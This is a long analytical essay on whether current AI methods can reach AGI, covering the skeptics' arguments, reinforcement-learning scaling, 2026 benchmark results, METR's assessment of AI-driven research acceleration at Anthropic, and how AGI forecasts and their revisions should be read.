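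The skeptics disagree on what to add. Marcus wants symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. LeCun has called combinations of symbolic AI and neural networks "incompatible" with how neural networks learn, according to Scientific American, and would rather have machines learn by interacting with the world. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also opposes adding hand-built symbolic parts. His "bitter lesson" is that general methods using lots of computation eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. But he and David Silver of DeepMind expect the next big advances to come from data that AI agents generate through their own experience, rather than from human text.

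### What the AAAI survey measured

The most quoted evidence for the skeptics' view is a survey in the AAAI report, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The report paraphrases the survey question and quotes only those phrases from it. Respondents were judging all current approaches, although Live Science described the question as being about scaling up large language models.

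The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. Academics know the field well, but most couldn't see what the leading companies were testing privately. Company researchers could, but they had a financial reason to be optimistic.

The 76% probably covers only some of the 475 respondents, not all of them as Brookings and Live Science reported, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. In the ethics chapter, nearly all the percentages fit a group of exactly 160 people. If between 31% and 55% of respondents answered the AGI questions, roughly 110 to 200 people gave the skeptical answer. The people who chose those questions may also have been unusually interested in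 AGI, whether they were for or against it.

The timing of the answers also matters because they date from the first months of reasoning models, before GPT-5. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) announced the finished report on March 7.

Even taken at face value, the result is compatible with AGI arriving soon. Someone who expects AGI in three years from today's methods plus one new idea could still answer that scaling alone is "very unlikely" to work. The survey also asked how much symbolic AI human-level reasoning would need, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. That is a more specific claim, about how to build such a system, and later models can provide evidence against it.

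### Why known methods might be enough

Brookings summarizes the optimistic argument from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The argument relies on scaling, better algorithms, and "unhobbling", which means letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by having it write out its reasoning or giving it tools.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lets a model improve without depending on human text, because it can discover solutions no person would have tried. Longer reasoning also improves results, because a model can use more compute on hard questions than on easy ones. People who think known methods can reach AGI say the missing abilities are matters of degree, because current models can already plan and remember a little, and known techniques could improve both.

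A scaling law doesn't prove that known methods can reach AGI, because it predicts a model's average error in guessing the next token, not which abilities the model will gain or when. Lower error also doesn't let a model change parameters that its developer has fixed. But a model with lower error might use workarounds such as notes well enough that it doesn't need to change its parameters for most jobs. Cheaper inference helps with this because it lowers the cost of longer prompts.

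In Sullivan's *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI's trillion-dollar assumption*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says compute is valuable not only for the final training run but also for the "innovation/experimentation engine" behind every new algorithm. This applies even if AGI requires a new idea, because researchers have many ideas and can only find out which ones work by training models. Epoch AI also says that having less compute makes it harder to run experiments. It says Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

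How much a compute saving helps with experiments depends on which work needs less compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. A method that halved the compute needed for those runs alone would leave only about 5% more for everything else. If it also halved the compute needed for everything else, OpenAI could do about 2.1 times as much of that work. A general improvement in training could therefore speed up the search for new ideas a lot, provided the search depends on experiments and not mainly on someone thinking of the right thing to try.

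### Does reinforcement learning run out?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the most detailed argument against further scaling. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he used OpenAI's charts to compare using more compute for reinforcement learning during training with using more for longer reasoning when the model runs.

For o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%. In training, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase was therefore worth about 30 points in inference but only 16 in reinforcement learning. A chart from the launch of o3 shows a similar slope, from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord's rule of thumb is that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain:

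100× inference ≈ 100² = 10,000× reinforcement learning

Ord then estimated how much more compute it would take to match the improvement from a full GPT generation. GPT-4, for example, used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as GPT-3. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching such a step would take roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute. By the same rule, it would take 1,000², or a million, times as much reinforcement learning compute. One reason reinforcement learning needs so much more is that it gives a model very little information. A long attempt at a problem may end in a single "right" or "wrong", whereas pre-training gives the model feedback on every token. Ord estimates that pre-training provides more than 10,000 times as much information per unit of compute.

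Reinforcement learning nevertheless looked cheap at first because developers started with so little of it. Here is what each tenfold increase does to the total bill if pre-training stays the same:

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training compute | Total training compute (pre-training = 1) | Cost of the tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8× |
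| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5× |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2× |

DeepSeek's R1 was near the top of this table. Its reasoning training took about 5.5% as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training. A chart from xAI suggests that by July 2025, Grok 4's reasoning training used as much compute as its pre-training. Ord thought other leading companies were close behind, and that another tenfold increase in reasoning training might still produce a jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5. After that, he expected progress to depend mostly on models reasoning for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

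Some readers replied that companies don't have to make one inefficient method a million times bigger. They have good reason to look for better methods, and Ord's slopes describe only the ones OpenAI was using. A training saving could matter most here. If someone makes reinforcement learning ten times as efficient, a company at the 100% row can take the next step without paying 5.5 times as much. Other readers disputed Ord's premise that pre-training had stalled. The million-fold figure is also uncertain because it combines several rough conversions, and one of the two estimates behind the first conversion came from a board game.

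Later results fit Ord's numbers better than his conclusion that developers "may have lost the ability" to turn compute into intelligence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on simulated office-style computer tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75. If longer reasoning were the only remaining source of improvement, Astra should have needed more time, not 47% less. Faster hardware or software might explain some of the time saved but not the higher score. These results don't refute Ord's slopes, because OpenAI may have spent far more on training or found a more efficient method, and Ord had allowed for one more jump.

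### What the models could do in 2026

OpenAI reports that Astra also scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's test. Both tests were designed to be very hard. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them.

According to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis*, OpenAI ran the ARC test with an adapter that kept Astra's reasoning from one step to the next, but compared the score with those of older models tested under less favorable conditions. The adapter therefore provided some of the memory that skeptics say models lack. That is a fair way to test a product that normally runs with such an adapter, but it exaggerates the improvement in the model itself. The ARC Prize team called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning, though not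 proof of general intelligence.

OpenAI says that before its release, Astra also helped solve long-standing mathematical problems. Those answers can't have been in its training data, because nobody had found them before.

Scores were lower on long practical tasks. Terminal Bench 4.0 tests messy, multi-step work in a computer's command line. MindStudio puts Astra's score at about 57.9%, compared with 55.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tasks are closer than mathematics problems to LEAP's definition of AGI, which is about doing professionals' jobs.

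The newsletter Latent Space got early access to Astra and tried it on every practical task its writers could think of. They were more impressed than its Terminal Bench score might suggest, and described Astra as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

Long jobs are harder partly because even rare mistakes add up. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes five steps in a row without a mistake 86% of the time, and 100 steps only 5% of the time:

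0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Real agents can do better by checking their work and trying again. That works well for a proof or a computer program, where a checker catches the mistake, but not for a report, which has no such checker to catch a wrong main conclusion.

### Which skeptical predictions failed

Predictions that progress was about to stall did badly. Live Science reported in 2025 that respondents thought technical bottlenecks had made benchmark scores plateau and kept OpenAI's "rumored" GPT-5 from appearing. GPT-5 came out that August. In July 2025, Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By September 2026, according to Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling Astra the automated research intern he had wanted. He has a commercial interest in saying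 so, but the newsletter's own assessment of Astra's engineering also suggests that AI agents are closer to the technician's level than Brookings thought.

Karpathy's record is mixed. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work" as employees, partly because they couldn't use computers, and that fixing this would take a decade. Astra's computer-use score came less than a year later. In a later podcast, *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, Autoresearch, and the Loopy Era of AI*, he said he was using agents so much that he felt nervous when part of his subscription went unused. But his standard was an agent that could work like an employee or intern, and neither a computer-use score nor one programmer's enthusiasm shows that agents have met it.

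LeCun's best-known claim is hard to test because it is about systems trained "on language alone", and the leading models now also train on images and practice using software. Their success therefore doesn't contradict him. Success on particular tests doesn't refute the AAAI respondents' 76% either, since that figure is about AGI. The respondents' view that reasoning needs to be at least half symbolic looks weaker, because Astra is a neural network and did extremely well on reasoning tests. However, symbolic software such as a proof checker may have helped train it.

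The original list of gaps now looks like this:

| Gap | Evidence from 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning | Computer tasks lasting about 40 minutes; 57.9% on long command-line jobs | Open-ended projects with no automatic check |
| Causal reasoning | Near-perfect score in unfamiliar games | The physical world, where a system can't try things cheaply |
| Reliability | 72.6% on office-style computer tasks | Avoiding or catching mistakes over many steps |
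| Lasting memory | An adapter kept Astra's reasoning between steps | Keeping and finding the right memories over months |
| Continual learning | None of these tests measured it | Getting better at a job by doing it |

Astra's best results are in areas where a computer can check the answer, so reinforcement learning can reward it. Brookings noted in 2025 that the gains from reasoning were limited to science, mathematics, logic and coding. Benchmarks can't easily show whether that is still true, because they also need checkable answers. If the gains are still limited in this way, more reinforcement learning of the present kind will make models excellent at checkable work but only good at judging which questions are worth asking.

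### Where known methods end

It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from scale and how much from new techniques, because OpenAI doesn't say. It attributes Astra to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making models behave as intended), all of which existed before. Latent Space calls Astra "lightly looped", which probably means that it sends information through some of its layers more than once. If so, its designers changed the kind of one-way circuit that Russell criticized. But researchers had experimented with looped networks for years, so even that change might count as making a known method work at scale.

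AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* offers a more useful scale than "known" and "new". It sorts advances into three sizes:

1. Business as usual, meaning steady research and engineering.
2. Standard breakthroughs, such as the work behind the first reasoning models in 2024.
3. Paradigm shifts, such as the pretrained transformer.

The article applies these categories to the abilities GPT-5 lacked, including long-term memory storage. Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio disagree about much in AI, but both co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues), which proposes a common way to measure such gaps.

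Reasoning models show why the boundary between known and new methods keeps moving. Reinforcement learning was decades old in 2024, and researchers already knew that language models do better when they write out their steps, but combining the two at scale was new. People disagree about whether the combination counts as a new method, and so about whether the skeptics were right that scaling up the 2023 recipe wasn't enough. That disagreement is about labels, because both sides accept that developers needed an addition and found it quickly.

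A fair test needs a fixed cutoff date, so a method counts as known if researchers had published it or were using it when the cheap model came out. Anything later counts as an addition. The question is then how many more additions AGI needs, and how large they must be. If business as usual is enough, a training saving helps directly, because every developer can use it to take the same methods further. If AGI needs one or two standard breakthroughs, the saving helps pay for experiments and makes the resulting method cheaper to scale up.

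Cheaper training would help least if AGI needs a completely different kind of learning system, unless AI systems help invent it. Astra has helped answer open questions in mathematics, but mathematicians had already posed them. Inventing a new way for machines to learn also requires working out which questions to ask. If AI systems become good at that, cheaper training could bring AGI closer even in this case.

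## Turn the saving into a change of date

An unexpected saving brings AGI forward by the time ordinary progress would have needed to deliver the same gain. At the growth rates of recent years, that is about five months for a threefold saving and eleven months for a tenfold one. These estimates hold only if some amount of effective compute is enough for AGI. They also leave out any speedup of AI research, which could bring AGI forward by much more.

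### Forecasts built on effective compute

Such a forecast needs three numbers. E₀ is the effective compute of today's largest training run, g is the factor by which it grows each year, and R is the effective compute that would be enough to train an AGI. After t years the largest run has E₀ × gᵗ, which reaches R when

t = ln(R ÷ E₀) ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Nobody knows R, so forecasters have long used the human brain as a guide. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives a short history of these predictions. In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on an estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 Shane Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same method to predict AGI in the late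 2020s.

A computer as fast as the brain might be able to run an AGI, but training one takes far more calculation. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated the compute needed for training, in four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a system like the human brain with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower that amount each year as algorithms improve, which is the same as raising effective compute.
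3. Project how much compute the largest training run could use, from the price of chips and developers' willingness to spend.
4. For each year, work out the probability that this amount exceeds the requirement.

Cotra combined several estimates of the requirement because they differed enormously. The lowest, about 10²⁴ FLOP, was based on what one brain does while growing up, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds (32 years). The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was based on the brain activity of all the animals in our evolutionary history. DeepSeek-V3 used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming an AGI, so the lowest estimate was too low, though Cotra had given it little weight. Cotra's median date for "transformative AI", with at least as big an impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050.

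The report came close on spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30% a year, while later estimates put the rate nearer threefold. An error that large can shift the date of AGI by years. Suppose AGI needs a million times today's effective compute, and physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year, g is 5.85 and AGI takes 7.8 years. If they improve threefold, g is 13.5 and AGI takes 5.3 years.

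Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model sets the requirement the way Cotra did but adds AI systems that gradually take over AI research. Davidson's own settings gave a date of 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's similar model, GATE, gives 2034.

### What a saving is worth in months

A method that is k times as efficient raises E₀ to k × E₀, so AGI arrives sooner by

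ln k ÷ ln g years

R has dropped out. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 should both move their dates by the same amount, provided they expect the same growth. With physical compute growing 4.5-fold a year and methods improving threefold, g is 13.5:

Threefold saving: 1.099 ÷ 2.603 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Tenfold saving: 2.303 ÷ 2.603 ≈ 0.88 years, or 11 months

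Other growth rates give quite different answers:

| Yearly growth of physical compute and of methods | Effective compute | Threefold saving | Tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× and 1.5× | 3× | 12 months | 25 months |
| 2× and 3× | 6× | 7 months | 15 months |
| 4.5× and 3× | 13.5× | 5 months | 11 months |
| 4.5× and 10× | 45× | 3.5 months | 7 months |
| Twice as fast as 13.5× | 182× | 2.5 months | 5 months |

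The last row roughly matches the pace that outside evaluators estimated for Anthropic in late 2026. If one year now brings as much progress as two years used to, effective compute grows 13.5², or about 182-fold, in a year. A saving brings the date forward by less when progress is fast, because developers would soon have reached the same effective compute anyway.

The change of date depends on the growth rate just before AGI arrives, which may differ from today's. If shortages of chips or money have slowed growth to threefold a year by then, a threefold saving made today brings AGI forward by a full year.

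The k in the formula is the surplus over the assumed trend, not the headline saving. Counting DeepSeek-V3's full tenfold advantage over Llama would shift the date by 11 months, but its 6.3-fold surplus shifts it by only 8.5. With better baselines, the shift shrinks to almost nothing. For the date to shift, the leading developers must also be able to use the method in their own large runs, and must not already have had it.

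A saving might also be a sign that methods are improving faster. A one-off gain moves the date by a fixed amount, but a faster rate moves it by more the further away AGI is. In the million-fold example, raising the yearly improvement in methods from threefold to fourfold brings AGI forward by about six months. If AGI needs only ten thousand times today's effective compute, the same change brings it forward by about four months.

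If no amount of compute is enough, R is infinite and no saving directly changes the date. Most people are unsure whether any amount is enough, so they should move only the part of their forecast that assumes some amount is. Suppose someone gives known methods a 40% chance of reaching AGI with enough compute and, if they can reach it, a 50% chance of doing so within five years. If a saving raises the second figure to 58%, the overall chance of AGI by this route within five years rises only from 20% to 23%.

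### When one saving leads to others

The formula assumes that methods improve at a fixed rate. In practice, researchers produce these improvements, using compute for experiments and, increasingly, AI systems as assistants. Cheaper training lets a developer run more experiments, and cheaper inference lets it run more AI researchers on the same chips. Both can lead to further savings.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a saving of k leads researchers to further savings of kᶠ, which lead to more in the same proportion. The total is then

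k^(1 + f + f² + …) = k^(1/(1−f))

With f = 0.2, a threefold saving brings the date about 6 months closer instead of 5. With f = 0.5, it brings the date 10 months closer. If f is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress keeps accelerating until something else stops it. Most of the argument about an "intelligence explosion" is over whether f, or some equivalent, is above or below 1.

AI can speed up AI research only so much, because ideas get harder to find and compute is scarce. After researchers have made the easy improvements, each further gain takes more work. Compute limits the speedup because experiments still take time to run. Suppose a research project needs a month of programming and two months of experiments on the company's chips. An AI that did the programming instantly would cut the project from three months to two, a 1.5-fold speedup. A thousand more copies of it would not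 shorten the project further. To go faster, the company would have to get more chips, use less compute per experiment or choose better experiments, a skill AI researchers call "research taste".

Cheaper training eases this shortage by lowering the cost of experiments. But if a method's advantage appears only in large runs, as much of the transformer's did, researchers still need large runs to find it.

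The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model includes both limits. Automated coding helps less and less as experiments run short of compute, so any runaway growth has to come mainly from better research taste. Whether growth runs away depends on whether AI takes less time to double the speed of research with each doubling. In the group's earlier model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first took six months, the next three would take 4.2, 2.9 and 2.1 months, and even an endless series would take only 20 months in total. In the new model's median case, with better taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. The same six-month doubling would be followed by doublings of 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months, and the acceleration would fade unless the company added compute.

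These results are very uncertain. In 38% of the new model's simulations the doublings still got faster, and in 17% they sped up at least as quickly as in the old model. The new model's estimate of how fast taste improves is based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Davidson and a co-author, Houlden, had instead used trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given performance. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the new model, called it the best available but trusted it less to predict how fast an explosion would be than when one might begin.

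There was little direct evidence either way at the time. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by the evaluation nonprofit METR, noted that some economic models predicted many years of progress within months once AI automated the research, but it also reported significant disagreement. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration.

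### What METR found at Anthropic

Companies' own figures on how much AI speeds up their research are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and doesn't measure their quality. In September, Anthropic estimated from its own models' ratings that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a quarter of the tasks doesn't necessarily produce a quarter of the progress, since the remaining tasks may be the ones that limit the pace of research.

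Staff surveys are weak evidence too. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Earlier METR research found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

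METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A chart from the assessment, reproduced by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows a yearly gain of about 15 points before October 2025 and 29 points after.

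| Measure of the speedup | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2× |

METR gave two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speedup. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

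Progress was already fast in the earlier period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. If METR is right, the new speedup adds to that acceleration.

The cause of the speedup matters as much as its size for the question of feedback. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration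 over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have been the most useful evidence for judging what a saving in training is worth. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

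Anthropic had earlier given the public a slightly lower figure, in an August risk report that called the speedup from AI significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but a twofold speedup is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

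### How much AI would have to help

Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra worked out in three steps what a doubling would require.

Better methods are only one part of effective compute. If physical compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. With the growth rates used above, methods would have to improve about 40-fold a year (182 ÷ 4.5) instead of threefold, which is 3.4 times the old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times the old pace, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it.

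Discovering better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery with the same chips grows with the square root of labor. Making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.

Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so a fixed amount of extra labor would not sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months at that pace, AI must be multiplying researchers' labor about tenfold to keep it up. Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes for everyone else, which is worth much more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them. Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

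The match between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers are uncertain. Staff reports have been too high before, and the second step depends heavily on the assumption that labor can partly replace compute. If experiments were a hard limit, no amount of labor would double the pace. So if METR is right about both the speedup and its cause, scarce compute hasn't stopped the feedback so far. It could still stop it later, as AI takes over the remaining human work and chips become the only thing in short supply.

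In Cotra's simple extrapolation, the acceleration keeps compounding and leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project reached a similar view four days later.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and leads to superintelligence by the end of that year. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but many readers mistook it for their expected date. *Introducing AI 2027* put Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion at 2028, while other authors' medians ran into the early 2030s. It suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

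Since then the group has forecast several milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI at least matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, which makes it the closest of the three to AGI.

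| Published | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Eli Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 | A new model with less benefit from partly automated research |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New ways of estimating what an Automated Coder requires |

The December 2025 model moved a central estimate for a similar milestone from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that partial automation speeds up research less. In the old model, if AI doubled researchers' output, progress stayed twice as fast forever, even though ideas get harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before full automation. Three other changes added about a year each: slower expected growth in compute and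 staff, treating experiment compute as a separate input, and updated parameters. Critics had said that the old model mostly reflected its authors' belief in an early explosion, and several of these changes support that criticism.

The new model set the requirement for an Automated Coder from METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that AI can complete at a given success rate. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, switched to a newer version of that data and added new models. Their estimates of how quickly the horizon doubles fell from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the requirement from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. With a four-month doubling time, that second change alone is worth about six months:

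log₂ 3 × 4 ≈ 6.3

So a large part of this revision came from a judgment about what the milestone requires, not from a measurement.

By August the authors wanted an alternative, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, proposed extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Uplift minus 1 measures the improvement over working without AI, and they assumed it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were a twofold uplift now, a doubling time of five months and a twentyfold uplift for an Automated Coder:

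log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The date depends heavily on today's uplift, which is badly measured. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. An uplift of 1.2 would move the date to 2029, and an uplift of 4 would move it to September 2027.

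The group's third method extrapolated revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Less than three months later, the group decided that its forecasts had been too slow.

### The November forecast

METR's assessment prompted the change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Adding 80% of the measured gain of 0.9 to a baseline of 1 gives the same number. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The 1.7 estimate also put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

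In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. They drew on several methods:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
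| Extend staff reports of how much AI multiplies their labor | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming software progress can feed on itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the full model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

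The full model gives the earliest date because it includes further acceleration from automation and most of the simulations that fit start with better research taste. The date moved later when simulations also had to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in a typical simulation that reaches 1.7 by November.

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems. Nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own reports, so those dates would all be wrong if Anthropic's progress were unusual or its index misleading. The similar dates in August didn't show that those forecasts were right either. Keeping only the simulations that match the latest observation doesn't fix the model, which failed to predict that observation. The authors looked for the cause of that failure but reached no strong conclusion.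 They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent. They warned of possible modeling errors but doubted that any would change the main result.

They also want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, because they think nobody is on track to make a SAR that behaves as intended. This preference doesn't make their forecast wrong, and readers can test it as 2027 goes on using the numbers and definitions they have published.

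The group's record so far is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while scores on a well-known coding benchmark were behind. A critic objected that the average mostly reflected measures like benchmarks and data centers, and that by the authors' own estimate, AI's contribution to research was only 17% of what they had predicted. The measure they put five months ahead of schedule in November is closely related to that contribution. Either research sped up remarkably within a few months, or at least one of the two estimates was far off.

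The November revision moved Kokotajlo's median for SAR forward by at least a year, which is a large shift compared with the effect of any cheap training run so far. With 13.5-fold annual growth, a saving in training would have to be 13.5 times larger than expected to move a date by a year. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6.3, even on the comparison most favorable to it.

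## Read forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Published dates for AGI run from the late 2020s to 2116, and a single survey produced both 2047 and 2116. A date means little until you know four things about it:

1. What has to exist for the forecast to come true?
2. When did the forecasters answer?
3. What did they assume, for example that AGI will arrive at all?
4. Who are they, and how good were their earlier forecasts?

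### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known forecasts come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% replied. The team paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that the replies wouldn't come mainly from people with strong views on AI risk.

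The survey results below come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The survey described human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Full automation of labor exists when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both describe what is technically possible, whether or not employers adopt it.

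| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | | | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job. Yet the 2023 respondents expected jobs to take 69 years longer. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this contrast "makes no sense" and suggested that the respondents had probably thought more clearly about tasks.

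Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but the two questions differed in more than one word. Only people who got the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the other question first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about that job may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs.

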